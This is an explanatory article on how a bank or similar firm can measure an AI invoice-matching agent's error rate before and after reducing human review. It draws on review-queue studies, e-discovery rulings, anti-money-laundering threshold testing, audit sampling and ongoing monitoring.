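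When the researchers took away the stated accuracy, the model's score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error counted four times as much as an escalation, a ratio at which the exact figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to use a reliable estimate but not to produce one. A bank that already has a tested confidence score doesn't need to train a model to compare that score with the threshold, because a line of ordinary code can do it without error.

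The study counts a prediction as correct if it matches what people did in the past. On the loan task, it marked an agent wrong for disagreeing with a lender's bad decision, and a loan's approval does not show that the borrower repaid it. A bank that copied this method would learn how often the agent agrees with its loan officers, including on any unfair decisions they made. The study also covers only choices between two options with known, fixed costs, and it did not test the largest commercial models.

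### Errors that a reviewer can correct

The cost formula uses a single catch rate for the clerk, but some errors are much easier to correct than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a review queue should account for this. They built 720 answers from public questions on financial tables and public scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained an inserted error, such as a changed number, a reversed direction or a claim broader than the evidence.

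A reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144. One queue ranked the answers by their estimated risk of being wrong, highest first. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by how easy that type of error would be to correct and how serious it was.

The two queues contained almost the same number of errors. The first left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and the second left 60.0%, the minimum possible, since 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 errors. But the evidence was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors in the first queue, compared with about 102 in the second. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with the first queue and 71.6% with the second.

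Fewer than half of a bank's matches will be wrong, so the researchers' tests with fewer errors are more relevant. When 5% of answers were wrong, the queues again missed about the same share of errors, and the share remaining after correction fell from 63.2% to 55.1%, a smaller benefit than in the tests with more errors.

The second queue included nearly all the changed numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. Weighted by severity, the errors it left unreviewed came to 0.67, which was worse than the first queue's 0.55. In an accounts department, a queue like this might fill up with mistyped amounts that the clerk can correct from the invoice, while a discount the agent applied to the wrong deliveries goes through unread.

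The size of the benefit depends on numbers the researchers chose by hand. They rated a changed number as fully correctable (1.00) and an overstated scope as hardly correctable (0.09). When they raised the ratings behind these figures by 0.2, the second queue lost its advantage. No human reviewers took part, so the study does not show which errors people would correct.

It also gives a reviewer no credit for stopping a wrong answer without knowing the right one. That would be too strict for payments. If the clerk sees that an invoice looks forged, she can hold the money before anyone works out what happened. The bank should ask how likely she is to notice each type of error, and give less weight to whether she could correct it. It could plant errors of each type to estimate these rates, and use them instead of a single 70%.

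### When handing over helps

Noticing a problem during a long task may not be enough for an agent, because a person may be unable to fix it. Suppose two invoices each have a 60% chance of being matched correctly. One comes from a supplier that the clerk knows recently changed its name. The other is a scan too blurred for her to read. Sending her the first is useful, but for the second the agent should ask the supplier for a new copy.

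In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this difference matters in ALFWorld, the simulated household in which Lin and colleagues tested agents' forecasts. Zhang and Wan's team replayed runs up to the same point and tried each available option from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert planning program, or giving up. A success scored 1 and a failure scored −1, with small deductions for each step and for handing over. Giving up scored zero. The team reports regret, the average difference between the best option's score and the chosen option's score.

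A controller that chose according to the predicted chance of failure had a regret of 0.506. Another controller, which learned from the results of all three options using information such as the number of steps so far and the agent's last action, had a regret of 0.110. To check that the type of training explained the difference, the researchers kept the inputs and method the same and changed only what the controller learned to predict. Regret was 0.513 when it learned to predict failure and 0.094 when it learned to predict the result of handing over.

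The failure predictions were reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74, but a high predicted chance of failure was not enough to decide between handing over and giving up. Where that chance was above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. Better calibration could not separate the two groups. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 46 points to less than one, but the regret stayed at 0.318 because the correction left the order of the cases unchanged.

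In a live test on 300 new tasks, the agent could hand over to GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and the overall success rate was 37%. The controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35%, and the overall success rate was 45%. Handing over every task from the start gave a success rate of 40%.

This is good evidence that the usefulness of a handover can differ from the risk of failure, but it is little evidence of how large the difference would be in an office. The tasks were simulated household chores, and the helper was a program or another model, never a person. In the live test, the better controller scored only 0.03 points above giving up on every task at the first decision. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was another attempt by the same model, regret fell by 0.03 and 0.02, and the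 smaller drop could be due to chance.

An accounts department can apply the idea without building such a controller. It can record why each match has a low score and use that reason to decide who should handle it. An unreadable scan goes back to the supplier, a disputed price goes to the buyer who agreed to it, and an unclear name goes to the clerk. If the clerk resolves almost none of the cases of a certain kind, the department should stop sending them to her and hold the payments until someone else can settle them.

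### Comparing three ways to route work

The simplest design is a **single threshold**, which sends every match below one score to the clerk. With a **fixed review budget**, she reviews a set number of matches, beginning with the lowest scores. A third design combines **confidence with severity**, and sends her the matches where review should prevent the most loss. The expected saving from reviewing a match is

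(1 − p) × catch rate × cost of an error − cost of the review.

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 matches in four groups. A review costs £20, and the clerk catches 70% of errors and causes none.

| Group | Matches | Chance that each is right | Cost of an error | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and clear | 700 | 99.8% | £200 | −£19.72 |
| Small and doubtful | 150 | 90% | £200 | −£6 |
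| Large and clear | 100 | 99% | £10,000 | £50 |
| Large and doubtful | 50 | 95% | £10,000 | £330 |

The average error in this batch costs about £1,900, so a manager who ignored the differences might use the 98.6% threshold from earlier.

| Design | Matches reviewed | Total expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | £6,800 |
| Single threshold of 98.6% | 200 | £15,600 |
| Budget of 100, lowest scores first | 100 | −£600 |
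| Confidence and severity, no limit | 150 | £21,500 |
| Confidence and severity, budget of 100 | 100 | £19,000 |

Assigning reviews by score alone loses money in this example because the clerk spends all her time on small payments. The figures are hypothetical, and the groups are unusually far apart. If every error cost the same, ranking matches by score or by expected saving would give the same order. Mandatory approval can also make much of this ranking unnecessary. If the bank already requires a person to approve all the large payments in this example, the clerk reviews exactly the 150 matches worth reviewing, and no threshold could improve on that. Weighing severity is then most useful for payments just below the approval limit.

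**A single threshold** suits items of similar value that take similar time to check, such as an audit firm's comparisons of routine domestic invoices. It is easy to understand, and an outsider can check whether the firm followed it. Its main weakness is that the workload varies. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, 400 matches may fall below the threshold on a day when the clerk expected 100, and she may rush them all.

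**A fixed budget** suits work with a set number of reviewers and a deadline, such as a law firm's search through 400,000 emails before a court date. Yu and colleagues show that it is best to review the items with the largest expected savings first and stop when the next review would cost more than it saves, even if there is budget left. If some items take longer to check, Park and colleagues suggest ranking them by expected saving divided by the cost of review, as a good approximation. For example, ten minutes on a match that should save £30 is a better use of time than an hour on one that should save £60.

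A review budget can be dangerous for payments because it limits the number of reviews even when the agent makes more mistakes than usual. If 400 matches are doubtful and the clerk has time for 100, the other 300 should wait until the next day. The bank can use a threshold to decide which payments may go out without review, and use the budget only to decide the order in which the clerk reviews the rest.

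**Combining confidence with severity** suits payments and loans, where the cost of an error varies widely and the firm can estimate it. It is harder to use for legal advice, since a partner can't easily put a price on a client losing a case it should have won. The partner could instead sort the work into three or four levels of severity, with a stricter threshold for each higher level. The formula would also give very little review to customers with small sums at stake, because it counts only the loss in pounds. A £200 mistake may be trivial to a large supplier but serious for someone on a low income, so a bank should include harm to customers in the cost of an error.

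A more elaborate estimate of risk does not always lead to better decisions. In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared a rule that used only the model's own confidence with a system that added other signals, such as disagreement between models and how unusual the day's weather was. The second system ranked errors slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869, but its decisions were worse, with a loss of 0.567 review units a day compared with 0.416. It had to recognise error risks of around 1%, and had fewer than 1,200 examples to learn from, about 8% of them errors. When the comparison was repeated with 12 prediction models, each approach had the lower loss on six. A bank should therefore test a simple threshold on the same invoices before paying for something more complicated.

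Yu and colleagues also tested a rule for unfamiliar cases. If a day's measurements were unlike almost everything in the training data, the system treated the chance of error as at least 50%, whatever score it had calculated. At a 50% chance of error, a £20 review by someone who catches every error is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than £40. An accounts department could use the same rule for an invoice in a new language or from a new kind of supplier.

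The rule can create a lot of work for reviewers. When the researchers applied the system to ten other river stations, it classed every case as unfamiliar and sent it for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only on the assumption that reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. A bank that starts accepting invoices from another country may have to hire enough people to review all of them at first.

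## The evidence to gather before reducing review

The cost calculations for the clerk's queue assume that the bank knows how often high-scoring matches are wrong. The bank has to measure this before she stops reading them, because hardly anyone will see the errors afterwards. In searching for evidence in lawsuits and monitoring bank accounts for money laundering, people already use machine scores to decide what to leave unread, and they test a sample of it.

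### Document review in litigation

In American and English lawsuits, each side must search its own records and give the other side the relevant documents. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, accepted the use of software for much of this search, in what appears to be the first such ruling. Five women had accused an advertising group and its American subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides agreed that MSL could use the software but disagreed about how.

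Under the plan Peck approved, senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one as relevant or not. Those decisions, and others on emails found by keyword search, trained the software to score every email from 0 to 100. The lawyers would then review at least 500 of its suggestions in each of seven rounds and correct any that were wrong. They could stop earlier if a round changed the number of relevant emails by less than 5% and produced no new highly relevant ones. Finally, they would read another random sample of 2,399 from the emails the software had marked irrelevant.

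With 95% confidence, a sample of that size estimates the percentage of relevant emails to within two points, even in the worst case, where half are relevant. If only 3% are relevant, the margin is about 0.7 points.

The final sample measures elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers also want to know recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. If a firm keeps 40,000 of 400,000 emails and finds that 1% of the other 360,000 are relevant, it has missed about 3,600. If 30,000 of the emails it kept are relevant, its recall is 89%. If only 1,200 are, its recall is 25%, although elusion is still 1%. The two sides in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed over which measure to use, according to the law firm Sidley.

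For the invoice agent, elusion is the error rate among released matches, and recall is the share of errors that the threshold sends to the clerk. In the earlier example, six of the 880 released matches were wrong, so elusion was 0.7%. The clerk received 24 of the 30 errors, so recall was 80%. Elusion must not exceed the tolerable error rate. The bank also needs recall to judge how much the score contributes, since elusion can be low simply because the agent makes few errors.

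MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, at $5 each. Peck refused to approve a cut-off before anyone knew how many relevant emails it would exclude. He accepted the rest of the plan because the parties had agreed to the software, there were too many emails to read, the alternatives were worse, the cost was proportionate, and MSL was open about its method. MSL would show the plaintiffs even the emails its lawyers had marked irrelevant, apart from legally privileged ones.

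Peck compared the software with the review people actually perform. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70% to 75% of the time. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searching with keywords thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%.

Four years later, the High Court in London approved similar software for 3.1 million files in a claim worth tens of millions of pounds (Matthews, 2016, *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*). Reading all the files would have cost several million pounds, while estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000 plus monthly fees. The trial was more than a year away, so the parties had time to try something else if the software failed. They had also agreed to use it, though agreement is not essential. Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues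 to grow* reports that the court approved the method against one party's wishes a few months later.

In the process Matthews describes, the parties fix the sample size in advance, and a person judges each sampled document without seeing the software's decision. A senior reviewer then examines every case where the two disagree. This repeats in rounds until the rate of overturned decisions falls within an agreed tolerance. If the first reviewer and the software make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the document.

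ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which a language model made the final decision on the relevance of 204,444 documents and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and error rates. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents LinkedIn produced. The plaintiffs never objected to the model making the final decisions, so the judge did not have to consider whether it should.

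*Schulte* is poor authority for skipping the test. LinkedIn said it was sampling the model's decisions, and the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the results, as Paul Hastings' *When the AI is the reviewer* points out. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, still considers elusion, precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) and recall important to a defensible process.

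A week later, the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to much stricter terms. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that they will disclose every prompt, send each other any change within three business days, and sample the documents the AI excludes at 95% confidence with a two-point margin. They expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate). On her podcast about electronic evidence, Kelly Twigger highlights the agreement's controls on combining search methods, since each method may discard relevant documents before the next runs. An accounts department has the same problem if a separate program removes supposed duplicates before they reach the agent.

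An elusion rate of 3% would be far too high for payments, but the method still applies. The bank's test is harder because the bank samples this quarter's matches to decide what to do with next quarter's, whereas a law firm samples the same collection of documents that it then discards. Nobody in the accounts department has the incentive that MSL's opponents had to look for mistakes in the samples, so the bank needs to have someone outside the department check them.

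### Testing below the line in money-laundering monitoring

Banks must report suspicious activity to the authorities. Their monitoring software typically raises an alert when transactions cross a threshold, such as cash deposits above £8,000 in a week, and an investigator reads the alert. Investigators normally don't review activity below the threshold.

Banks use a below-the-line test to find out whether the threshold is too high. *AML Model Validation Requirements*, from the software vendor Sphinx, gives the steps. The bank lowers the threshold in a test system, replays past transactions, and has people review a sample of the extra alerts. If a threshold of £7,000 would have produced 2,000 more alerts last year, investigators might review a random sample of 300. If they would have reported nine, the bank has probably missed about 60 and should consider lowering the threshold. If they would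 have reported none, the bank can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the extra alerts were suspicious.

An above-the-line test tightens the threshold instead. It is closer to what the accounts department needs because it concerns alerts that people currently read. Protiviti's *Tuning suspicious transaction monitoring scenarios* adds a comparison with the suspicious activity reports the bank has already filed. That comparison is partly circular, since investigators decided what to report and the bank rarely learns whether they were right.

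Regulators accept thresholds that banks have tested and can explain. New York's rules require testing of a monitoring program before and after it goes live, and documentation of its thresholds and assumptions (Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). The Central Bank of the UAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* gives similar guidance and says that changes to monitoring systems should require approval from the compliance officer, the money-laundering reporting officer or senior management.

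Examiners also do their own testing of transactions below the threshold. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), they have taken action against institutions that let staff availability, rather than effective testing, determine the results. An accounts department would make the same mistake if it picked its threshold because the clerk has time for 120 matches and then looked for evidence to support it.

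It is also a mistake to tolerate no misses. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes an expectation that a monitoring system should miss none of the cases that led to past suspicious activity reports, which it says results in ineffective programmes that raise too many alerts. If a bank rejects any threshold that would have released a single past error, one wrong match scored at 99% may force the clerk to keep reading almost everything.

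Below-the-line testing usually concentrates on items near the threshold, which makes sense if the score ranks items well, because most of the remaining errors should be there. But a forged invoice may score 99.9%, so the accounts department has to sample from all the matches it would release without review, including those with the highest scores.

### Defining errors and setting the tolerable rate

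The accounts department should write down what counts as an error before it looks at any results. Paying the wrong supplier clearly counts. It is less obvious whether to count a payment that goes to the right supplier but is matched to the wrong one of two identical invoices, because the supplier gets the right amount and only the records are wrong. If people decide such cases after seeing how many there are, they will be tempted to call them harmless.

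Three levels of severity are probably enough for invoices. An error is minor if it affects only a reference, moderate if the bank can recover the money, and serious if the money may be gone or the mistake could recur in every payment to that supplier. Peck similarly distinguished a discarded email that adds nothing to the case from a "smoking gun", which might by itself be a reason to retrain the software.

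The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* complained that nobody had decided how many relevant emails would be acceptable in the final sample. Judge Peck thought it was too early to decide, since the cost of the search and the scope of the case were still unknown. A judge could settle any dispute later. The bank already knows roughly what its errors and its clerk cost, and it will have no judge to settle disputes, so it should set the tolerable error rate before reducing review.

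Lighter review saves money only if the error rate is low enough. If the clerk spends half a minute on each of 1,000 small matches, her time costs about £333. At an error rate of 0.5%, five of the matches are wrong. If she catches 60% of errors and each costs £200, her review prevents losses of about £600, so the bank should keep it. At 0.1%, her review prevents losses of only about £120. The break-even rate in this example is a little under 0.3%, before counting any correct matches she wrongly changes.

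### Running in parallel and drawing the sample

The clerk should review every match in the parallel run without knowing which ones the threshold would have released. The department should choose the model version, prompt and threshold before starting and keep them unchanged. If it changes any of them during the run, the earlier results apply to a different system. The run should include a month end and, if possible, a quarter end, when unusual invoices arrive and people hurry.

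The department also needs new data for this test. If it chose the threshold using September's invoices, it can't use the same invoices to show that the threshold works. If it tests 20 set-ups, each with a true error rate of 0.5%, on separate samples large enough to give 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The sample must come only from matches that the threshold would have released. If the department samples all 1,000 daily matches, the 120 doubtful ones will raise the measured error rate above that of the matches the bank plans to release. Software should select the sample at random, giving each eligible match an equal chance, because a manager who picks "typical" invoices will probably leave out the strange ones.

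Experienced accountants then work out each correct match from the original invoice, order and delivery record, without seeing the score, the agent's answer or the clerk's decision. Two of them should label each item separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The third should also recheck a random sample of the matches on which everyone agreed, to avoid the weakness in the process that Matthews describes. The department can add known errors to the labelling queue to estimate how many the labellers miss, but should exclude them from the agent's results.

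### How many matches to label

If the true error rate is t, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n matches is (1 − t)ⁿ. The department wants a sample so large that, if the true rate were at the tolerable limit, it would have at most a 5% chance of finding no errors:

(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − t).

For a tolerable rate of 0.5%, n is 598. A good approximation is to divide three by the tolerable rate, which gives 600.

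Labellers who miss some errors make the agent look more accurate than it is. If they miss 30%, a true error rate of 0.5% will be measured as 0.35%, and the department will have only the lower figure to use in the formula.

| Tolerable error rate | Sample with no errors found, if labellers catch every error | Sample with no errors found, if they miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |
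| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

The adjustment assumes that labellers are equally likely to miss any error. If they all miss a convincing forgery, a larger sample will not reveal it.

The sample size hardly depends on how many matches the bank releases, provided that number is much larger than the sample. A bank that releases 50,000 matches a quarter needs about the same sample as one that releases five million. At £20 for each careful check, paying one labeller to check 598 matches would cost about £12,000, and 2,995 matches would cost about £60,000. A small firm may find this hard to afford. The FSB draft says smaller institutions and lower-risk uses may need only some of its practices, or modified versions, but a firm that checks 59 matches still can't claim a limit below 5%.

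The 95% figure describes the reliability of the test. It is not the probability that the agent meets the standard, and it is unrelated to the agent's own confidence scores.

A test that allows no errors can also reject good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% limit, has only about a 55% chance of getting through 598 matches without an error. If the department instead labels about 1,550 matches and allows up to three errors, the same agent has about a 93% chance of passing, while an agent at the 0.5% limit has about a 5% chance. The larger test costs about £19,000 more per labeller, but that may be less than the cost of rejecting a good system.

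### Why repeated templates count for less

Many suppliers send the same invoice every month with a new date and amount. If the agent can read one of these, it can probably read the next fifty, so checking all of them provides little new information. If it misreads the layout, it may get all fifty wrong.

A simple random sample gives a valid limit on the error rate during the parallel run, even when errors cluster in this way. Predicting next year's rate is harder because new suppliers will bring new templates. The strength of the department's evidence about unfamiliar templates depends more on how many different templates it has tested than on how many invoices.

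Statisticians estimate the loss with

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the average number of items per template and r measures how strongly results within a template agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. If 598 invoices come from 100 templates, with about six from each, and r is 0.5, the effective sample is about 171. Finding no errors then supports a limit of about 1.7%, not 0.5%. If r is 1, the department has only 100 independent tests and can claim about 3%.

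A finance team whose test invoices come mostly from a few suppliers would learn more by adding suppliers than by labeling more invoices. Running the trial for longer also helps if new suppliers appear. A law firm testing contract summaries has the same problem when most of its 3,000 contracts come from two standard forms.

### Comparing the agent with the existing review

The department should also record what the clerk did with each sampled match. For example, the labellers might find three wrong matches among 2,995 that the agent would have released. If the clerk had corrected one of the three but changed two correct matches to wrong ones, her review would have left four errors instead of three. That difference is too small to prove that her review adds errors, but the bank would have little reason to pay for it on these matches. Three errors in this sample also put the 95% upper limit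 on the agent's error rate at about 0.26%, which meets a tolerable rate of 0.5% but not one of 0.1%.

If she had corrected all three errors and introduced no new ones, the result would still be within the 0.5% limit, but the department would know that lighter review meant more errors. It would have to justify the extra errors by the money saved or by better work elsewhere.

During the parallel run, the reviewer still reads 1,000 matches a day, so the department can't tell whether she would check more carefully if she read only the 120 low-scoring ones. It could test this by giving her only the low-scoring matches on a few days, while a colleague reviews the rest, and comparing her catch rate on those matches with her rate on normal days.

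### Checking subgroups and rare payments

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a particular kind of invoice is high. If 30 of the 598 sampled matches involve foreign suppliers, finding no errors among them only supports an upper limit of about 9.5% on that group's error rate. To show that foreign invoices meet the 0.5% standard, the department needs a separate sample of about 598 of them. It should choose the groups before the trial, using differences that could plausibly affect the agent, such as language, currency, scan quality and whether the supplier is new.

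A group that is too small to test, such as Polish invoices, should stay under full review until the department has collected enough cases to test it. This may be inconvenient, but it is easier to defend than assuming that the agent reads Polish invoices as well as English ones.

Rare, high-value payments provide too few cases for sampling to establish a low error rate. If the bank makes 40 payments above £100,000 in a year and the agent matches all of them correctly, its error rate for such payments could still be around 7%, so they should always require human approval. Staff can also test the agent on invented cases, such as a duplicate invoice with a new number or a genuine invoice with altered bank details. If an invented forgery gets a high score, staff have found a weakness, but these tests can't measure how often real forgeries will arrive.

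### Stopping rules and approval

Stopping a trial when the results look good and extending it when they don't makes an agent more likely to pass. Under the plan to label 598 matches and allow no errors, the department might find one error and then want to label more. If it had planned from the start to label 947 matches and allow one error, it could pass the agent on that result. But if it will accept either no errors in 598 or one in 947, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

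The department should therefore write down the sample size, the number of errors it will allow and any planned extension before labelling begins. It also needs rules for stopping early. A serious error, such as a payment to a fraudster's account that the threshold would have released, could pause the trial until someone explains it, even if the overall error rate is acceptable. If the department then fixes the cause, it has a new system and needs a new sample. Excluding the error because its cause has been fixed would defeat the purpose of the test.

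Someone other than the manager who wants to save the clerk's time should approve the change. At a bank, this might be the head of financial control, advised by independent validators. The approver needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful one, the labellers' estimated miss rate, and the groups for which there is too little evidence. The approval should cover a specific version of the agent, a threshold, a list of invoice types and a maximum value, and it should have an expiry date. If the accounts department later connects the agent to a new payment system, the approval no longer applies.

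### What audit sampling adds

Auditors have used sampling for decades, and the PCAOB's standard for it is AS 2315. When auditors test whether a control works, they set a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. Auditors will recognize the sample of 59 in the table, which suits a test at 95% confidence with a tolerable rate of 5% and no expected failures.

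An audit can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time because a failed control does not necessarily mean a wrong payment. If a manager forgets to sign one payment in 20, most of the unsigned payments may still be correct, and the auditors have other evidence about the accounts. The accounts department is counting wrong payments, so it should not use the auditors' sample size of 59.

AS 2315 separates sampling risk, the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, from nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor looking at an error and failing to recognise it. The sample sizes above control only sampling risk, unless the department adjusts for the errors its labellers miss. If auditors can't examine a selected item, for example because the document is missing, under the standard they should consider the reasons and ordinarily count it as a deviation. The department should do the same with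 an invoice that nobody can find, because replacing it with an easier one would bias the sample.

The standard also recognises that auditors may need to examine some items in full because they can't justify any sampling risk. This supports checking every very large payment rather than sampling them. For the rest, auditors often care more about how much money is wrong than how many items are, so they can use monetary-unit sampling, which selects random pounds and checks the payment each one belongs to. A £40,000 payment is then 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a £40 one. If the accounts department selects 598 pounds this way and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.5% of the money is wrong.

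### What conformal risk control guarantees

Some suppliers may offer a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method, which uses matches with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a set limit. The loss could be 1 if the agent releases a wrong match, and 0 if the match is correct or goes to the clerk. Raising the threshold then never increases the loss, which the method requires.

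With n labelled matches, the bank picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong matches released + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 999 labelled matches and a limit of 0.5%, a firm can use the lowest confidence threshold that would have released no more than four wrong matches without review. This guarantees that the next match has, on average, at most a 0.5% chance of being both wrong and released.

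The 0.5% is a share of all matches, including those that go to the clerk, so if the bank releases only half of them, 1% of the released ones could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all the labelled sets the bank might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular set may do worse. If the bank checks a random sample of 598 matches released at the threshold it will actually use and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of released matches are wrong. The average guarantee needs as few as 199 labelled matches because it is weaker.

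It also assumes that the labelled matches and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. This assumption is reasonable if both come at random from the same stream of invoices and the agent stays the same. It fails if the supplier updates the model, the bank takes over a company with different customers, or fraudsters learn which invoices get high scores. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers matches overall and could fail badly for foreign invoices alone.

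The method is still a good way to choose a threshold before the parallel run. If the confidence score is bad, the guarantee will still hold, but the threshold will have to be so high that the agent releases very little, which at least makes the problem visible. The random sample can then test the threshold on new matches.

### Weak evidence

A supplier's benchmark may show that its agent matched 99.6% of invoices correctly. The bank needs to know whose invoices they were, what counted as an error, and whether the supplier had tuned the agent on them. Even an honest result describes invoices other than the bank's own, so it is a good reason to choose that agent for a trial but doesn't replace the trial.

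Average accuracy measured on the bank's own records has a similar weakness. If the agent is right 98% of the time overall, its high-scoring matches might be almost perfect or no more accurate than the rest.

A low override rate can mean that the matches are correct or that the clerk has stopped reading them. Managers may still find it the most persuasive evidence because it comes from the bank's own staff. Money-laundering monitoring has a similar problem. The Wolfsberg Group lists the ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports among the measures banks use to judge their programmes, but that ratio leaves out suspicious activity that never raised an alert.

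A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because suppliers are quick to complain about missing money but may not notice or report a duplicate payment.

### Published results

No published deployment in banking, law or audit appears to report the error rate among released items before and after a firm reduced human review. The closest regulatory programme is the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI services in real conditions with the regulator's support. QA Financial, a trade publication, quotes the FCA's head of advanced analytics as saying that the programme examines the whole system, including its governance, human involvement, evaluation methods and controls on inputs and outputs. That would include many of the questions in a parallel run, but the article gives no error rates or other outcomes, so a product's participation in the programme shows only that it was tested.

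Litigation has produced more detail about methods than about results. The *Schulte* order did not require LinkedIn to reveal its elusion rate, and the 3% in *Cerebras* is the parties' expectation, not a measurement. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that both sides proposed generative AI as an agreed way to review documents, which shows that they accepted the method but doesn't establish how accurate it is.

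The best published numbers still come from research on the older software. Matthews quotes an Irish judgment that cites a 2009 comparison, in which manual reviewers found 59.3% of the relevant documents on average and machine-assisted reviewers found 76.7%. Precision was 31.7% for manual review and 84.7% for machine-assisted review. These figures support comparing a machine with real reviewers instead of perfect ones, but they don't measure performance on invoices. The software also learned from lawyers' decisions in each case, whereas a language model may not have been trained on the firm's own documents.

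Firms that have run such trials may prefer not to publish their error rates, since customers and regulators would read them. A bank that wants outside evidence could ask its supplier to introduce it to another customer, then ask that customer how many released items it sampled, who labelled them, and how many were wrong.

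## Watching for failure after review is reduced

When the clerk stops reading high-scoring matches, the bank loses the corrections that used to show when something had gone wrong. It therefore has to keep checking a sample of released items for as long as it uses the agent, and decide in advance which results would require the clerk to resume reading high-scoring matches.

### Checking a weekly sample

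Suppose the agent releases 880 matches a day, or 4,400 a week, and the tolerable error rate is 0.5%. Every week an accountant picks 50 of them at random and works out the right answer for each without seeing the score. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 22% if the error rate is 0.5% and 64% if it is 2%.

If the department restored full review after every error, it would do so 11 or 12 times a year even if the agent performed no worse than the bank had agreed to accept. Staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. A week without errors is not very reassuring either, because 36% of weeks would have none even at a 2% error rate.

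A cumulative rule combines the results of many weeks. The department keeps a tally, adding one point for each error in the sample and subtracting half a point each week, but never going below zero. If the tally reaches three, the clerk goes back to reading everything. At an error rate of 0.5%, the accountant finds one error every four weeks on average, so the weekly deduction keeps the tally near zero. At 2%, she finds about one a week, and the tally tends to climb. Quality engineers call this a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart and have used it since the 1950s.

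| | Alarm at every error | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm, at a 0.5% error rate | 4.5 weeks | About 270 weeks |
| Average time to a justified alarm, at a 2% error rate | 1.6 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

These averages assume that errors are independent and that the accountant recognises all of them. The cumulative rule gives far fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. At a 2% error rate, the agent would release about 560 wrong matches in 6.4 weeks, compared with about 140 at the tolerable rate. If the accountant checked 50 matches a day and updated the tally daily, the alarm would take about six working days to go off, and there would be a false alarm roughly once a year.

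More checking may cost more than it saves. Fifty careful checks a week at £20 each cost £1,000. The clerk's quick look at all 4,400 matches cost about £1,470, so this department saves very little by releasing them. A bank with ten times as many matches could use the same sample and would save about ten times as much of the clerk's time.

The tally measures only how often errors occur. A single payment to a fraudster's account should stop releases immediately, and somebody should find the cause of every error in the sample, even when the tally is low.

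### New kinds of invoice and new versions of the model

A building contractor might start billing in stages, with several invoices for one order. The agent could read the first invoice correctly but match it to a payment for the whole order. Its confidence score may stay high because every field is legible and the order number is right, so the department can't rely on low scores to reveal unfamiliar work. The department can compare each week's suppliers, languages and layouts with those in the parallel run. The FSB also suggests checking for drift, meaning gradual change in the data or the model, and repeating the tests a firm ran before launch. The clerk should review every staged invoice until the department has tested the agent on enough of them.

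AI agents can fail at one part of an audit while doing well elsewhere. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) describes a trial in which KPMG had more than 100 agents audit a FTSE 250 company alongside its ordinary team. KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents went much deeper than the team in several cases. But one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to intervene. Staff were checking the agents' work periodically, and KPMG did not rely on the trial when it signed off the accounts. A firm that had already reduced review because the agents did well elsewhere might have missed the failure.

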